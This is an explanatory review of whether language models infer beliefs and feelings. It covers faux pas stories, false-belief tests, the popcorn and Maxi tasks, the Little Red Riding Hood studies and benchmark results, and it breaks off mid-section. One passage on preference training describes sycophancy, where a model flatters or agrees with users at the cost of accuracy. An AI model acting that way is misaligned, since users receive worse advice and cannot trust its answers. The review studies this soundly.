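# Whether language models understand what a listener wants to hear: belief inference and social judgement

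## What it takes to know what a listener wants to hear

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to other people and to use these to predict their behaviour. Psychologists test an advanced form of it with stories about faux pas. A faux pas is a remark that unintentionally hurts or embarrasses the listener, usually because the speaker did not know or had forgotten some fact. In one story from the *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Child Version)* by Baron-Cohen, O'Riordan and colleagues (1999), Jill has just moved into a new house, and she buys new curtains and puts them up. Her best friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones.

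Most adults see what went wrong. Researchers now test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with stories like this one, and disagree about the results. The models do well on many questions about what a character knows, but it is less clear whether they can tell how a remark will make someone feel or whether a person should make it.

### Four tasks in one story

To understand this scene, or to handle it better than Lisa did, a person has to work out what Lisa knew, how Jill felt, which expectation Lisa broke, and what she could have said instead.

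The story never states what Lisa knew. A reader has to infer it from the fact that Lisa arrived after the curtains were up, and from her remark, which a friend would hardly make about something Jill had just chosen. Lisa probably thought the previous owners had left the curtains behind. Working out what someone knows or believes, including what they believe falsely, is called belief inference. The children's test checks it with the question "Did Lisa know the curtains were new?", and the correct answer is no.

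Inferring Jill's feelings requires different information. She picked the curtains and has only just hung them, and the criticism comes from her best friend, so she probably feels hurt or embarrassed. The remark hurts whether or not Lisa knew, though Jill may forgive it sooner once she realises that Lisa did not.

The broken expectation is a norm of appropriateness, a shared expectation about what people may say or do in a given situation. The text does not say that visitors should not call new curtains horrible. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* that readers must bring this knowledge with them, and that without it they cannot infer the characters' mental states either. Lisa's ignorance is the most likely explanation only because friends do not normally insult each other's purchases on purpose. Without that expectation,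 she might just as well have known and not cared. Answering the question about Lisa's knowledge therefore requires social knowledge as well as belief inference.

Neither the children's test nor the adult version includes a question about what Lisa could have said instead. One answer appears in a matching control story in the children's test, where a friend looks at a newly bought rug and says it is just like her own new one. A child who hears that story only has to notice that nothing is wrong with it. Finding a harmless remark is a different task, because many would do, such as asking whether the curtains came with the house, and the speaker has to choose one before she sees the listener's reaction.

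Psychologists divide theory of mind into a cognitive part, inferring what others think, and an affective part, inferring what they feel. Eddy (2019) notes in *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of tests for psychiatric and neurological patients, that the faux pas task draws on both, since it involves the speaker's mistaken belief and the listener's upset. Social judgement means working out how a remark or act will make someone feel and whether it is appropriate. Working out the feeling is affective theory of mind, but judging appropriateness also requires knowledge of norms, which are not states of any one person's mind.

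These abilities may fail separately. In the *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Adult Version)* (1998), Stone and Baron-Cohen advise against reporting only an overall score. They score separately whether a person detects the blunder, explains why the remark was inappropriate, understands why the speaker made it, tracks what the speaker knew, and describes how the listener felt. In the scoring guide, they also report that even patients with severe brain injury who misread the speaker's intention describe the listener's feelings correctly. They base this on clinical experience and give no figures, but the patients they describe keep the affective part while losing some of the cognitive part.

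### Three senses of the phrase

Knowing "what a listener wants to hear" can mean knowing what would please her now, what she would want to hear if she had the facts and time to think, or what is appropriate to say to her. The same sentence often meets all three criteria, so the differences are easy to miss.

What would please a listener most, what she would want to hear on reflection and what is appropriate to say can all differ, as a small extension of the curtains story shows. Suppose Jill asks Lisa's opinion while Jill's mother stands in the doorway. Jill and her mother have argued about taste all week, the new curtains clash badly with the carpet, and the shop takes returns until Saturday. At this moment, Jill would most like to hear that her curtains are far nicer than the ones her mother chose for the living room. On reflection, she would rather learn about the clash while she can still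 get her money back. Lisa should say neither with the mother listening, since the compliment would insult the mother and the criticism would embarrass Jill in front of her. The appropriate response is to remark on how much Jill has done in a week and bring up the carpet by phone that evening.

A speaker needs to know different things for each sense of "what a listener wants to hear". To please Jill now, Lisa has to predict one immediate feeling. To tell Jill what she would want to hear on reflection, Lisa has to know Jill's longer-term aims and a fact that Jill lacks. To speak appropriately, Lisa has to know the local norms and who else is in the room. The senses also differ in how quickly Lisa can discover a mistake. Jill's face shows within a second whether a remark has pleased her, but Lisa may not learn Jill's considered view until Saturday, if at all.

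### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Developers first adjust those values until the network predicts a huge body of human writing well. It can then produce text by picking one word or fragment after another. Further training turns this predictor into an assistant. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers then fit a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* such that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))). If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it rises as A's score increases relative to B's. The developers then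 adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers train models on human approval as well as on written principles, ratings from other models and tasks with checkable results, but human approval bears directly on the three senses. A rater reads an answer once and does not live with the consequences. Developers can instruct raters to reward accuracy and good manners, but the scores may still favour answers that please at first reading. One possible result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Training can also make a model more cautious. For example, a model that has learned not to invent facts may decline to guess at something a human reader would take as obvious.

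### Recognising, judging and avoiding a blunder

The faux pas test measures whether someone recognizes a blunder. A person can see that Lisa blundered and still do the same thing at the next housewarming. The test question, whether anyone in the story said something they should not have said, also hints that somebody may have.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) removes most of the hints. Its stories are two sentences long and avoid words such as "see", "notice" or "believe". In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Only the question about awareness mentions Mary's mind. To judge her conduct, the model has to take her ignorance into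 account without being prompted to. Gu and colleagues call the answer about awareness explicit theory of mind, and the prediction and the judgement applied theory of mind. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) uses "applied" more broadly, for answering questions about social stories, including those in the faux pas test.

In conversation, a model is in Lisa's position. No one asks it what the listener knows. It has to pick up her circumstances bit by bit from her messages, and to make a remark rather than assess one. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer et al., 2024) makes a related distinction between literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, and functional theory of mind, which is adapting to a partner during an interaction. It reports that many open-source models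 predicted well but struggled to adapt, even to partners who followed very simple rules. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a gap between knowing and doing, in which a model's stated predictions are a poor guide to what it then does.

Newer models have narrowed that gap in at least one setting. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play a game instead of reading a story. The model was an employee who repeatedly chose to work or shirk, against a computer-run employer who chose whether to inspect and adapted to the employee's habits. DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 all earned more when prompted to predict the employer's choice before making their own. Without that prompt, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, earned about as much as the human players. The result is evidence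 that a model can act on what it infers about another player's choices, but it doesn't test tact, because the employer has no feelings to hurt.

### Two opposed claims

People who are better at inferring what others believe also tend to have better social skills. The classic measure of belief inference is the false-belief test, which tells a story about a character who misses a change and then asks what the character now thinks or will do. According to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), people's scores on such tests correlate with detecting lies, understanding non-literal language and avoiding faux pas. Psychologists therefore have some reason to treat belief inference and social skill as signs of each other. Language models, however, acquire their abilities from text and ratings, so the same correlation may not hold for them.

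On one view, models track beliefs but lack social judgement. The main support for this view comes from SimpleToM. In a revised version of the study, GPT-5 correctly answered 98.5% of the questions about awareness, 64.4% of those about behaviour and 40.0% of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. Guessing would give 50%, so a lower score suggests a systematic error, such as judging a character by what the reader knows instead of by what the character knows. The error can persist even with help. When Gu and colleagues showed GPT-4o its own answer about the character's awareness, its score on the judgement questions rose from 15.3% to 42.2%, which is still below chance.

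The opposing view is that the supposed gap comes from how researchers test models. The same reminder raised the judgement score of another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 24.9% to 84.1%, which is hard to explain if the model had no capacity for judgement. Models can also fail tests for reasons unrelated to understanding minds. *Understanding Large Language Models*, an overview from 2026, reports that many errors on altered false-belief stories come from a weak grasp of the physical world. A model that has learned only from text may not register that a character can see what is inside a transparent bag.

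Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, give two competing hypotheses: either the model lacks some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to a prediction, or it has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it consistently. They tested three fairly small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, predicted behaviour correctly 28.9% of the time unaided and 63.2% of the time when reminded of the character's mental state. They note that improvement with help shows that ordinary testing understates what a model can achieve, but doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge. Errors that remain despite the help also don't prove that the model lacks the ability.

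Much of the disagreement is about what a reminder does. Those who blame the tests think it removes an obstacle that was hiding the model's ability. Those who see a real deficit think it does the hardest part of the task for the model, because tact is largely a matter of noticing, without being prompted, that the other person's knowledge and feelings matter. A guest who behaves well only when someone whispers "she may have chosen these herself" has poor tact. Both sides can accept every number above and still disagree about this.

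The claim that models lack social judgement also combines two gaps that need separate evidence. One is between answering a question about a mind and using that answer unasked. The other is between inferring beliefs and judging feelings and norms. The Pringles story bears on the first gap but not the second, because Mary hurts nobody's feelings and breaks no rule of manners by paying for mouldy chips. The curtains story does involve feelings and manners, but there the model's difficulty was with the belief. In 2023 GPT-4 correctly identified that such remarks would hurt the listener but did not give a definite answer on whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. It did give one when Strachan and colleagues asked which was more likely.

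## Working out what other people know and believe

The false-belief test goes back to a story that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told to children in the early 1980s. Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard, and Maxi leaves for the playground. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. Wimmer and Perner asked the children where Maxi would look for the chocolate when he came home.

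### How the test works and when children pass it

To answer correctly, a child has to remember where the chocolate was at first, notice that Maxi was out when his mother moved it, and use what he last saw to predict where he will look. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* reports that in the original study, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Psychologists usually say that children pass at about four. In another version, the unexpected-contents task, a child finds sweets in a crayon box and has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find.

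Both versions are first-order, because they concern one person's belief about the world. A second-order question concerns a belief about someone else's belief, and children can usually answer one at around six. *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (van Dijk, 2025) describes a version in which Sally and Anne are in a park where an ice cream van stands by the fountain. Anne runs home for her wallet. The ice cream man tells Sally that he is moving to the swings, then meets Anne on the way and tells her too, without Sally knowing. Sally goes to Anne's house and hears that Anne has left to buy ice cream. The test question is where Sally thinks Anne went, and the correct answer is the fountain. Both girls know where the van is, and the only false belief in the story is Sally's belief about what Anne knows. Jill's belief about whether Lisa knew the curtains were new is also second-order.

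Infants may understand more than the pointing task suggests. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when an actor who had not seen a toy move reached for it in its new location, as if they had expected her to search in the old one. As van Dijk recounts, some researchers conclude that the ability to attribute beliefs is innate or develops very early, and that the language demands of the standard test hide it. Others explain the infants' gaze by simpler processes and think that children learn to attribute beliefs gradually, through conversation and stories. On a compromise view, people have a fast, basic system from early on and a slower, more flexible one that develops later. If the standard test is hard for young children partly because of its wording, a language model has an advantage with that part of the test.

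### Popcorn, chocolate and the first model results

The best-known results on language models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced the models tested. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) had models continue stories such as one in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. In the first version of the study, GPT-3.5 continued the words "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate" 99% of the time. Kosinski concluded that GPT-3.5 performed about as well as a nine-year-old.

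Within weeks, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the stories so that the character would no longer have reason to hold a false belief. When he made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to Sam believing that it held chocolate. The figure was 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. The model gave a 99% probability to Mark thinking the cat was in the basket, although he had put it in the box himself. An early draft reported one more error, which Ullman later traced to a double space before a sentence.

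Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, the failure suggests that it never learned the method, despite its high score. Kosinski replies that eight stories built from two of his forty tasks are weak evidence of how often a model fails, and that a model may misunderstand transparency and still understand beliefs.

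Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this explanation by making small changes to the transparent-bag story. They found that models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that spelling out such implications removes many of the errors. How far this excuses the failures is debatable, since the link between seeing and knowing is part of what children learn about minds. The missed inference also does not explain the errors in the stories about the trusted friend and Mark and the cat, where nothing is transparent.

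Kosinski's revised study addressed part of the criticism. It has 40 tasks, half about unexpected contents and half about moved objects. Each task consists of a false-belief story, three closely matched true-belief controls, and versions of all four with the two contents or places swapped. In the controls for the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag holds. Each story has one prompt about the facts and one about the character's belief, and a model must get all 16 prompts right to solve the task. A model choosing at random between the two possible words would solve a task once in 65,536 (2^16) attempts on average.

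The older model's score fell from 90% on the first set of stories to 60% when Kosinski rewrote them, and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. It solved 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the tasks about moved objects. A model that had only learned to assume that characters are wrong could not have scored this well.

Kosinski compares the 75% with the performance of six-year-olds, but the children's figure comes from an analysis of 178 earlier studies, which generally used more lenient scoring. The 2023 experiments that van Dijk reprints allow a more direct comparison, because 37 children aged seven and eight took the same first- and second-order tests as 11 models. The models also took rewritten versions of the tests, and both groups had to explain their answers. GPT models with further training as assistants did better than the other models and often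 better than the children. Models trained only to predict text mostly failed.

Most studies of altered stories assumed that people would pass them, but Strachan and colleagues tested this. On the standard test, including newly written stories, both people and models made almost no errors. On alterations like Ullman's, the GPT models did poorly, but 757 human participants also failed half of the alterations. People have a theory of mind, so failing an altered story can't by itself show that a model lacks one. But a model's mistakes still count against it on the alterations that people handled well.

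### What a model can learn from words alone

Wimmer and Perner designed their test for children, who talk to people, watch them and are corrected by them. Researchers can use text-trained models to study how much of the ability a learner could get from language alone. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. Their 192 passages follow the Maxi pattern. The first character is present when someone moves the object in half of the passages, and away in the other half. Each passage stops just before naming a place, after words such as "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the".

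For every passage, the researchers computed

log P(old place) − log P(new place),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word. A positive value means that the model favours the old place, which is correct only if the character missed the move. In 14 of the 41 models (34%), the value depended reliably on whether the character had been there. The best models answered 74.5% of the passages correctly and the average was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. People reached 82.7%. A tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about eight percentage points, but seven larger models in a supplementary test still scored only between 57.8% and 73.4%.

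Both people and models were also more likely to choose the old place when the last sentence used "thinks" rather than "looks for", whether or not the character had seen the move. Speakers tend to say "Alex thinks Bo went to the shop" when they are unsure or believe otherwise, and "Alex knows" when they agree, so "thinks" itself hints that the belief is wrong. The size of this effect in people was in the middle of the models' range, but the character's presence during the move affected people more than it affected any model. Trott and colleagues conclude that patterns of words could account for people's response to "thinks" and for some of their sensitivity to what a character has seen, but not all of it. The models had read far more text than any person ever will, so too little exposure to language probably doesn't explain why they were less sensitive.

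The sample leaves out the strongest commercial models, which might well do better. Developers do not disclose enough about how they train those models for anyone to tell what text alone contributed to their performance. The result therefore concerns what models can learn from word statistics and does not establish a limit on what AI systems in general can do.

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* tests 17 open models on the same passages and scores the two kinds of story separately. Larger models did better when the character had missed the move and worse when the character had seen it. The pattern is clearest in OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, measured after text training but before any training as assistants. The table gives the share of correct answers, and "action" stands for endings such as "goes to get the book from the".

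| Size of model (billions of adjustable values) | Missed the move, "thinks" | Missed the move, action | Saw the move, "thinks" | Saw the move, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 25% | 75% | 77% |
| 7 | 56% | 4% | 69% | 100% |
| 13 | 94% | 54% | 19% | 90% |
| 32 | 98% | 83% | 35% | 75% |

The largest model was nearly perfect on false-belief stories ending in "thinks", but it was right only about a third of the time on the same question in true-belief stories, where the character had watched the move. Testing only the first kind of story would therefore overstate its ability to infer beliefs. To check whether the verb was responsible, the researchers isolated the difference that "thinks" makes to the internal activity of the assistant version of the 7-billion-parameter model, then added or subtracted that difference. Adding it on false-belief stories that ended in an action raised accuracy,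 as did subtracting it on true-belief stories. Adults also find the true-belief passages slightly harder, but the gap is much smaller than the model's.

### Current models and the question of who saw what

Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering, which helps with altered stories, though *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) describes two alterations that such models still got wrong. In one, about a flower that someone moves, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" in its reasoning summary and gave the answer to the standard version. The paper's explanation is that the change isn't obvious until a reader pictures the scene.

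In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models on longer stories, with lies, misperceptions and news that arrives late. They focused mainly on nested questions, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) used a test of this kind in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, and found that GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them at the sixth level of nesting. But a question with four names doesn't always require four steps of thought, because if all four people watched the last move together, it is enough to remember where the cake went.

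An audit by You and colleagues therefore counts how many separate events a question depends on. They split the question into what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on, and find the latest event that settles each part. The number of different events is the question's effective order. In an existing test called Hi-ToM, only three of the 120 questions at the fourth level had an effective order of four. The audit did not cover the questions that Street and colleagues used, but it shows that such a test can easily measure less than it seems to.

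On new questions where every level depends on a different event, accuracy fell steeply. The first level asks only what one character believes. GPT-6 Sol, answering directly, got 92% right at that level, 62% at the second and 32.5% at the fourth. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored between 60% and 72.5% at the first level and between 14.5% and 17% at the fourth. People also did poorly, scoring 33.3% overall in a small pilot, though they could not reread the stories. The first-level results are more relevant to ordinary conversation, where remarks often depend on whether one person has heard the latest news but rarely on four nested beliefs.

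Part of the difficulty is combining information that the models can extract. You et al. had each model list who saw or heard each event, and who knew that they had, then used a simple program to look up the answer. On the written narratives, this raised GPT-6 Sol's accuracy at the fifth level to 90%, from 44% when it reasoned step by step on its own. DeepSeek's rose from 14% to 81%. A model's lists may therefore be enough to work out what a listener knows, even when its direct answer is wrong.

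### Why a model may find the test easier than a child does

Three-year-olds who fail the Maxi story usually point to the green cupboard, where the chocolate is. GPT-3.5 made the opposite mistake on Ullman's alterations, predicting that characters would hold false beliefs when they had the information to form true ones. This difference suggests that the test puts different demands on children and models.

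A child has to hold back their own knowledge of where the chocolate is to say where Maxi will look for it. Strachan and colleagues point out that people need this inhibition to pass the test, whereas a model's success may have a simpler explanation. The model has only a text that mentions two cupboards, and it has no inclination of its own to look in either one.

Young children may also lack a way to represent a belief separate from their own. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) illustrates this with a small programming language for describing what people know and choose. In its example, a friend has to guess what is in a box that is labelled as candy but contains a pencil. With a "thinks" statement, a programmer can give the friend a separate, false belief, and the program predicts that the friend will guess "candy". In a reduced version of the language without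 that statement, the closest available program lets the friend use the observer's own knowledge and predicts "pencil", as a young child would. Language models learn from text full of sentences about what people think, so they get a lot of practice with the kind of statement that the reduced language lacks.

Even without a viewpoint of its own, a model can still answer from the facts rather than from what a character believes. In nearly every false-belief story that ended with a character acting, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model sent the character to the object's real location. In SimpleToM, too, GPT-5 did far better when asked what a character was aware of than when asked what the character would do. Models do best when the question itself mentions a belief.

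In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to rule out simpler explanations such as learned associations, as scientists who study animal behaviour do. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked for a simpler explanation inside two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B. They studied attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier words to the current one. They recorded each head's output on one story, inserted it into another and measured how far the answer shifted. One group of heads, in the middle layers, signalled whether a character's belief still matched the world. A largely separate group, in later layers, retrieved the old or the new location.

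The first group of heads was not specific to beliefs. Mostly the same heads responded when a photograph showed a food truck at an address it had since left, and when a line of Python code had copied a list before someone changed the original. When the researchers added Qwen's signal for an outdated photograph to belief stories, it pushed the answer towards the alternative location at least as strongly as the signal from belief stories did. The signal from code had about three quarters of that effect. In people, by contrast, an area on the right side of the brain responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs.

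A model that passes can therefore keep an outdated version of the facts separate from the current one and pick the version the question requires. Speakers need this ability, but it can work without anything specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out additional machinery for beliefs, and their stories are simple. They also cite an earlier study in which GPT-4o answered only 9% of questions correctly on stories selected to be hard for it, so the mechanism may not carry over to complicated plots.

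Ullman argued in 2023 that a test could be valid for children but doubtful for machines, because we have other reasons to think that children reason about minds. Later evidence suggests a practical reason for similar caution, because three-year-olds find the false-belief story hard and the true-belief control easy, while for many models the control is harder. A model's score therefore means little unless it covers both.

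The text gives even a model that passes both the two possible answers, since it names the old place and the new one. The curtains story instead leaves the reader to infer Lisa's belief.

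## Predicting how someone will feel

How hurt Jill feels by Lisa's remark about the curtains depends partly on what she thinks Lisa knew. The remark is an insult if Jill believes Lisa recognised the curtains as her choice, but she may laugh if she believes Lisa blamed the previous owners. To predict how a remark will make a listener feel, a speaker has to work out what the listener believes and how that belief will make them feel. Children can usually work out what someone falsely believes at about four, but many cannot predict how that person will feel as a result until they are six or seven.

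### How a feeling depends on a belief

Many feelings depend on whether a person believes she has, or is about to get, what she wants. Suppose Anna wants juice and sees a carton with a juice label, but her brother has filled it with milk. Anna is pleased until she takes a sip. Psychologists call this a belief-based emotion because it depends on what the person believes, even when the belief is false.

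A person's feeling is a function of what she desires (*d*) and what she believes (*b*), written *f*(*d*, *b*). The state of the world (*w*) affects her feeling only by changing *b*. A child who uses *f*(*d*, *w*) instead, comparing Anna's wish with the actual milk, will still be right most of the time, because most everyday beliefs are true. The mistake shows only when the person's belief is false, so researchers look for it with false-belief stories.

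Children understand early that desires affect feelings. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) summarise experiments in which three-year-olds correctly described people as happy when they got what they wanted and sad when they did not. Children understood surprise later, since predicting it requires thinking about what a person expected as well as what she wanted. According to Grazzani, Ornaghi and colleagues (2018), in *The Relation Between Emotion Understanding and Theory of Mind in Children*, children understand at three or four how desires affect feelings. At six or seven, they understand how beliefs affect feelings and that a person can feel one thing and show another. They understand mixed feelings at eight or nine.

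### Little Red Riding Hood and the delay in children

The best-known test uses the story of Little Red Riding Hood, who walks to her grandmother's cottage, where a wolf has eaten the grandmother and is waiting in her clothes. A child hears the whole story, then answers questions about the walk. Little Red Riding Hood wants to see her grandmother and expects to find her at home, so she should feel happy. *The mysterious emotional life of Little Red Riding Hood* (Harris, de Rosnay and Ronfard, 2014) reports that four- and even five-year-olds often say she is afraid, although they accept that she knows nothing about the wolf.

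In one experiment of this kind, 45 children aged three to six moved a figurine along a path from the girl's house to the cottage. At each of four stops, they said whether she knew about the wolf and whether she felt happy or scared. In 84% of their answers, they correctly said that she did not know. After 45% of those correct answers, they then said that she was scared. Seven children said she was scared because she was thinking about the wolf, though they had just said she did not know about it.

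Part of this gap may exist because the first question was easy. A child can tell that Little Red Riding Hood does not know about the wolf just by noticing that she cannot see into the cottage, which is simpler than saying what she falsely believes. In a second experiment, 30 children therefore answered a harder question, whether she was thinking about her grandmother or the wolf. This made the gap smaller but did not close it. The children correctly chose the grandmother 65% of the time, but after 24% of those correct answers they still said she was scared.

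Bradmetz and Schneider (1999), in *Is Little Red Riding Hood afraid of her grandmother?*, found the same contradiction in five experiments with 254 children aged three to eight. Most children who passed the standard false-belief test gave inconsistent answers about what the character believed and how she felt. Their answers became consistent only at age seven or eight.

### Explanations for the delay

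Children might understand a false belief before they can predict the emotion that follows from it because the question about feelings demands more language or imagination. de Rosnay, Pons and colleagues (2004) examined both possibilities in *A lag between understanding false belief and emotion attribution in young children*. They gave 51 children a standard story, in which the children had to imagine the character's reaction, and two videos of a real infant whose reaction was visible, strong in one and weaker in the other. The delay appeared in all three tasks. In a second experiment, 75 children heard the story and watched the video with the strong reaction. Visible emotion that contradicted the right answer made the task harder, but it did not account for the delay.

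Children with better language skills were more likely to connect the false belief with the right feeling, as were children whose mothers described them in terms of thoughts and feelings. However, Seidenfeld, Ackerman and Izard (2017), in *Attributing emotions to false beliefs*, found a delay after allowing for verbal ability and the demands of the tasks. They tested 85 four- and six-year-olds on several emotions. The six-year-olds did better than the four-year-olds and better than chance, whichever emotion the question was about. Seidenfeld and colleagues conclude that children acquire a new concept of how beliefs produce feelings and apply it to all emotions at once.

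Another possibility is that children have the concept but cannot stop thinking about the wolf. Harris and colleagues report that children's mistakes about a character's feelings become more common as the character gets closer to the surprise. In the experiment with the figurine, 14 of the 45 children did worse at the two stops nearer the cottage than at the two further away, and only two did better. The same thing happened in a story with a pleasant surprise, about a turtle whose friends are hiding in his house. As the turtle approached his front door, more children said that he was happy, although he thought nobody could come to play. Children have the same concepts at every stop, so a missing concept cannot be the whole explanation.

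Bradmetz and Schneider attribute the delay to difficulty coordinating two judgements. They propose that young children judge what a character thinks and what she feels separately, without checking one answer against the other, and that greater mental capacity at seven or eight lets them combine these judgements into one consistent idea of what the character believes. This would explain why seven children said Little Red Riding Hood was thinking about a wolf she did not know about.

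Children also have this problem when they think about themselves. Bender, Pons and colleagues (2011), in *Do young children misunderstand their own emotions?*, tested 45 children aged five to seven with a version of the unexpected-contents task. The children were better at identifying false beliefs than the feelings based on them, even when the feelings were their own. Difficulty imagining another person's position therefore cannot fully explain the delay. The children seem to have trouble connecting beliefs to feelings.

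### Patients who can infer thoughts but not feelings

If inferring thoughts and inferring feelings are partly separate abilities, an adult might lose one and keep the other. In studies published in 2006 and 2007, the neuroscientist Simone Shamay-Tsoory and her colleagues tested patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. *Intersections and Divergences Between Empathizing and Mentalizing* reports that these patients had difficulty with tasks that involved feelings, such as working out the emotion behind an ironic comment, but their ability to infer what others thought was intact.

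The same region has many connections to areas that process emotion, including the amygdala. Shamay-Tsoory proposes that one system infers beliefs and intentions while another infers feelings, and that the damaged region may combine the two kinds of information. This resembles Bradmetz and Schneider's idea of coordination, although the children were still developing an ability that the patients had lost.

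A patient who fails only the questions about feelings may fail them because they are harder. Stone and Baron-Cohen describe patients with the opposite problem, which makes this explanation less likely, but their evidence is only clinical experience.

*Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network* describes false-belief tasks as the standard measure of inferring thoughts and faux pas tasks as the measure of inferring feelings. But faux pas stories also test belief inference, so someone who passes the false-belief test and fails the faux pas test may have trouble with feelings, with manners or with combining several inferences.

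Researchers also disagree about the brain regions involved. *Schizophrenia as a Disorder of Social Communication* points out that many patients in earlier studies had head injuries or epilepsy, which can cause widespread damage that scans miss. It describes a patient with damage confined to the medial prefrontal cortex, a region that imaging studies had linked to theory of mind, who passed a battery of theory-of-mind tests. This case is a reason for caution about where the two abilities are located, but it is weaker evidence about whether a person can lose one and keep the other, since the patient had lost neither.

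Inferring what someone feels also differs from feeling it with them. *Autistic traits and positive psychotic experiences modulate the association of psychopathic tendencies* separates the first, affective theory of mind, from the second, emotional empathy. The tests that researchers give to language models measure only affective theory of mind.

### Early results with language models

The early comparisons of models and people did not show that models were worse with feelings than with beliefs. In *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) assembled six tests, called EPITOME. They mainly tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had not trained on human preference ratings. One test used Ernest Hemingway's story "The End of Something", in which a couple argue and break up. Hemingway hardly describes what they think or feel,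 so readers have to infer it from what they do.

GPT-3 scored 62% on eight questions about the characters' states of mind, while 227 people averaged 46%, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-3 also answered every question about the plot correctly, while people averaged 83%. The 55 people who also got every plot question right averaged 57% on the questions about states of mind, and GPT-3 ranked in the middle of that group. Its lead over the full group may therefore reflect careful reading more than special insight into feelings.

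The same model scored 74% on false-belief passages, significantly below the human average of 83%. It also had trouble using what a speaker knew to interpret what she meant. For example, suppose someone in a cold room with a broken heater says "it's cold in here". If she knows the heater is broken, she is probably complaining, but if she doesn't, she may be asking someone to turn it on. GPT-3 treated every such remark as a request.

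In *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?* (2024), Attanasio and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite pattern. In early 2024, they gave ChatGPT 13 stories in Italian about lies, persuasion, irony and the like, and asked whether the character was telling the truth and why she said what she did. GPT-4 got all 13 right. They also gave ChatGPT 58 short stories and asked what the main character would feel. GPT-4 named an accepted emotion for 38 of them (65.5%) and did worst on sadness and anger. GPT-3.5 named an accepted emotion for 53.4%.

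GPT-4's scores of 100% on thoughts and 65.5% on feelings did not differ significantly from those of typical adults, who took the same tests in two groups of 54. People evidently found the emotion stories harder too, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 understood thoughts better than feelings. The marking was also strict. An answer counted only if it was on a list of target emotions and their synonyms, so a sensible answer that was missing from the list scored nothing, and there was no credit for explaining what the character felt. GPT-3.5 did score significantly below the typical adults on emotions, so the test could detect a large weakness.

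### Predictions that match most people's

Researchers can avoid a fixed list by asking many people and comparing the models' answers with theirs. Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) did this with 567 people and three models in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*. In one story, Amy has applied to a local state college and a private one. The story says which college she wants and whether she thinks she can influence the decision. She gets into only one, and the participant chooses among four emotions, such as joyful or disappointed.

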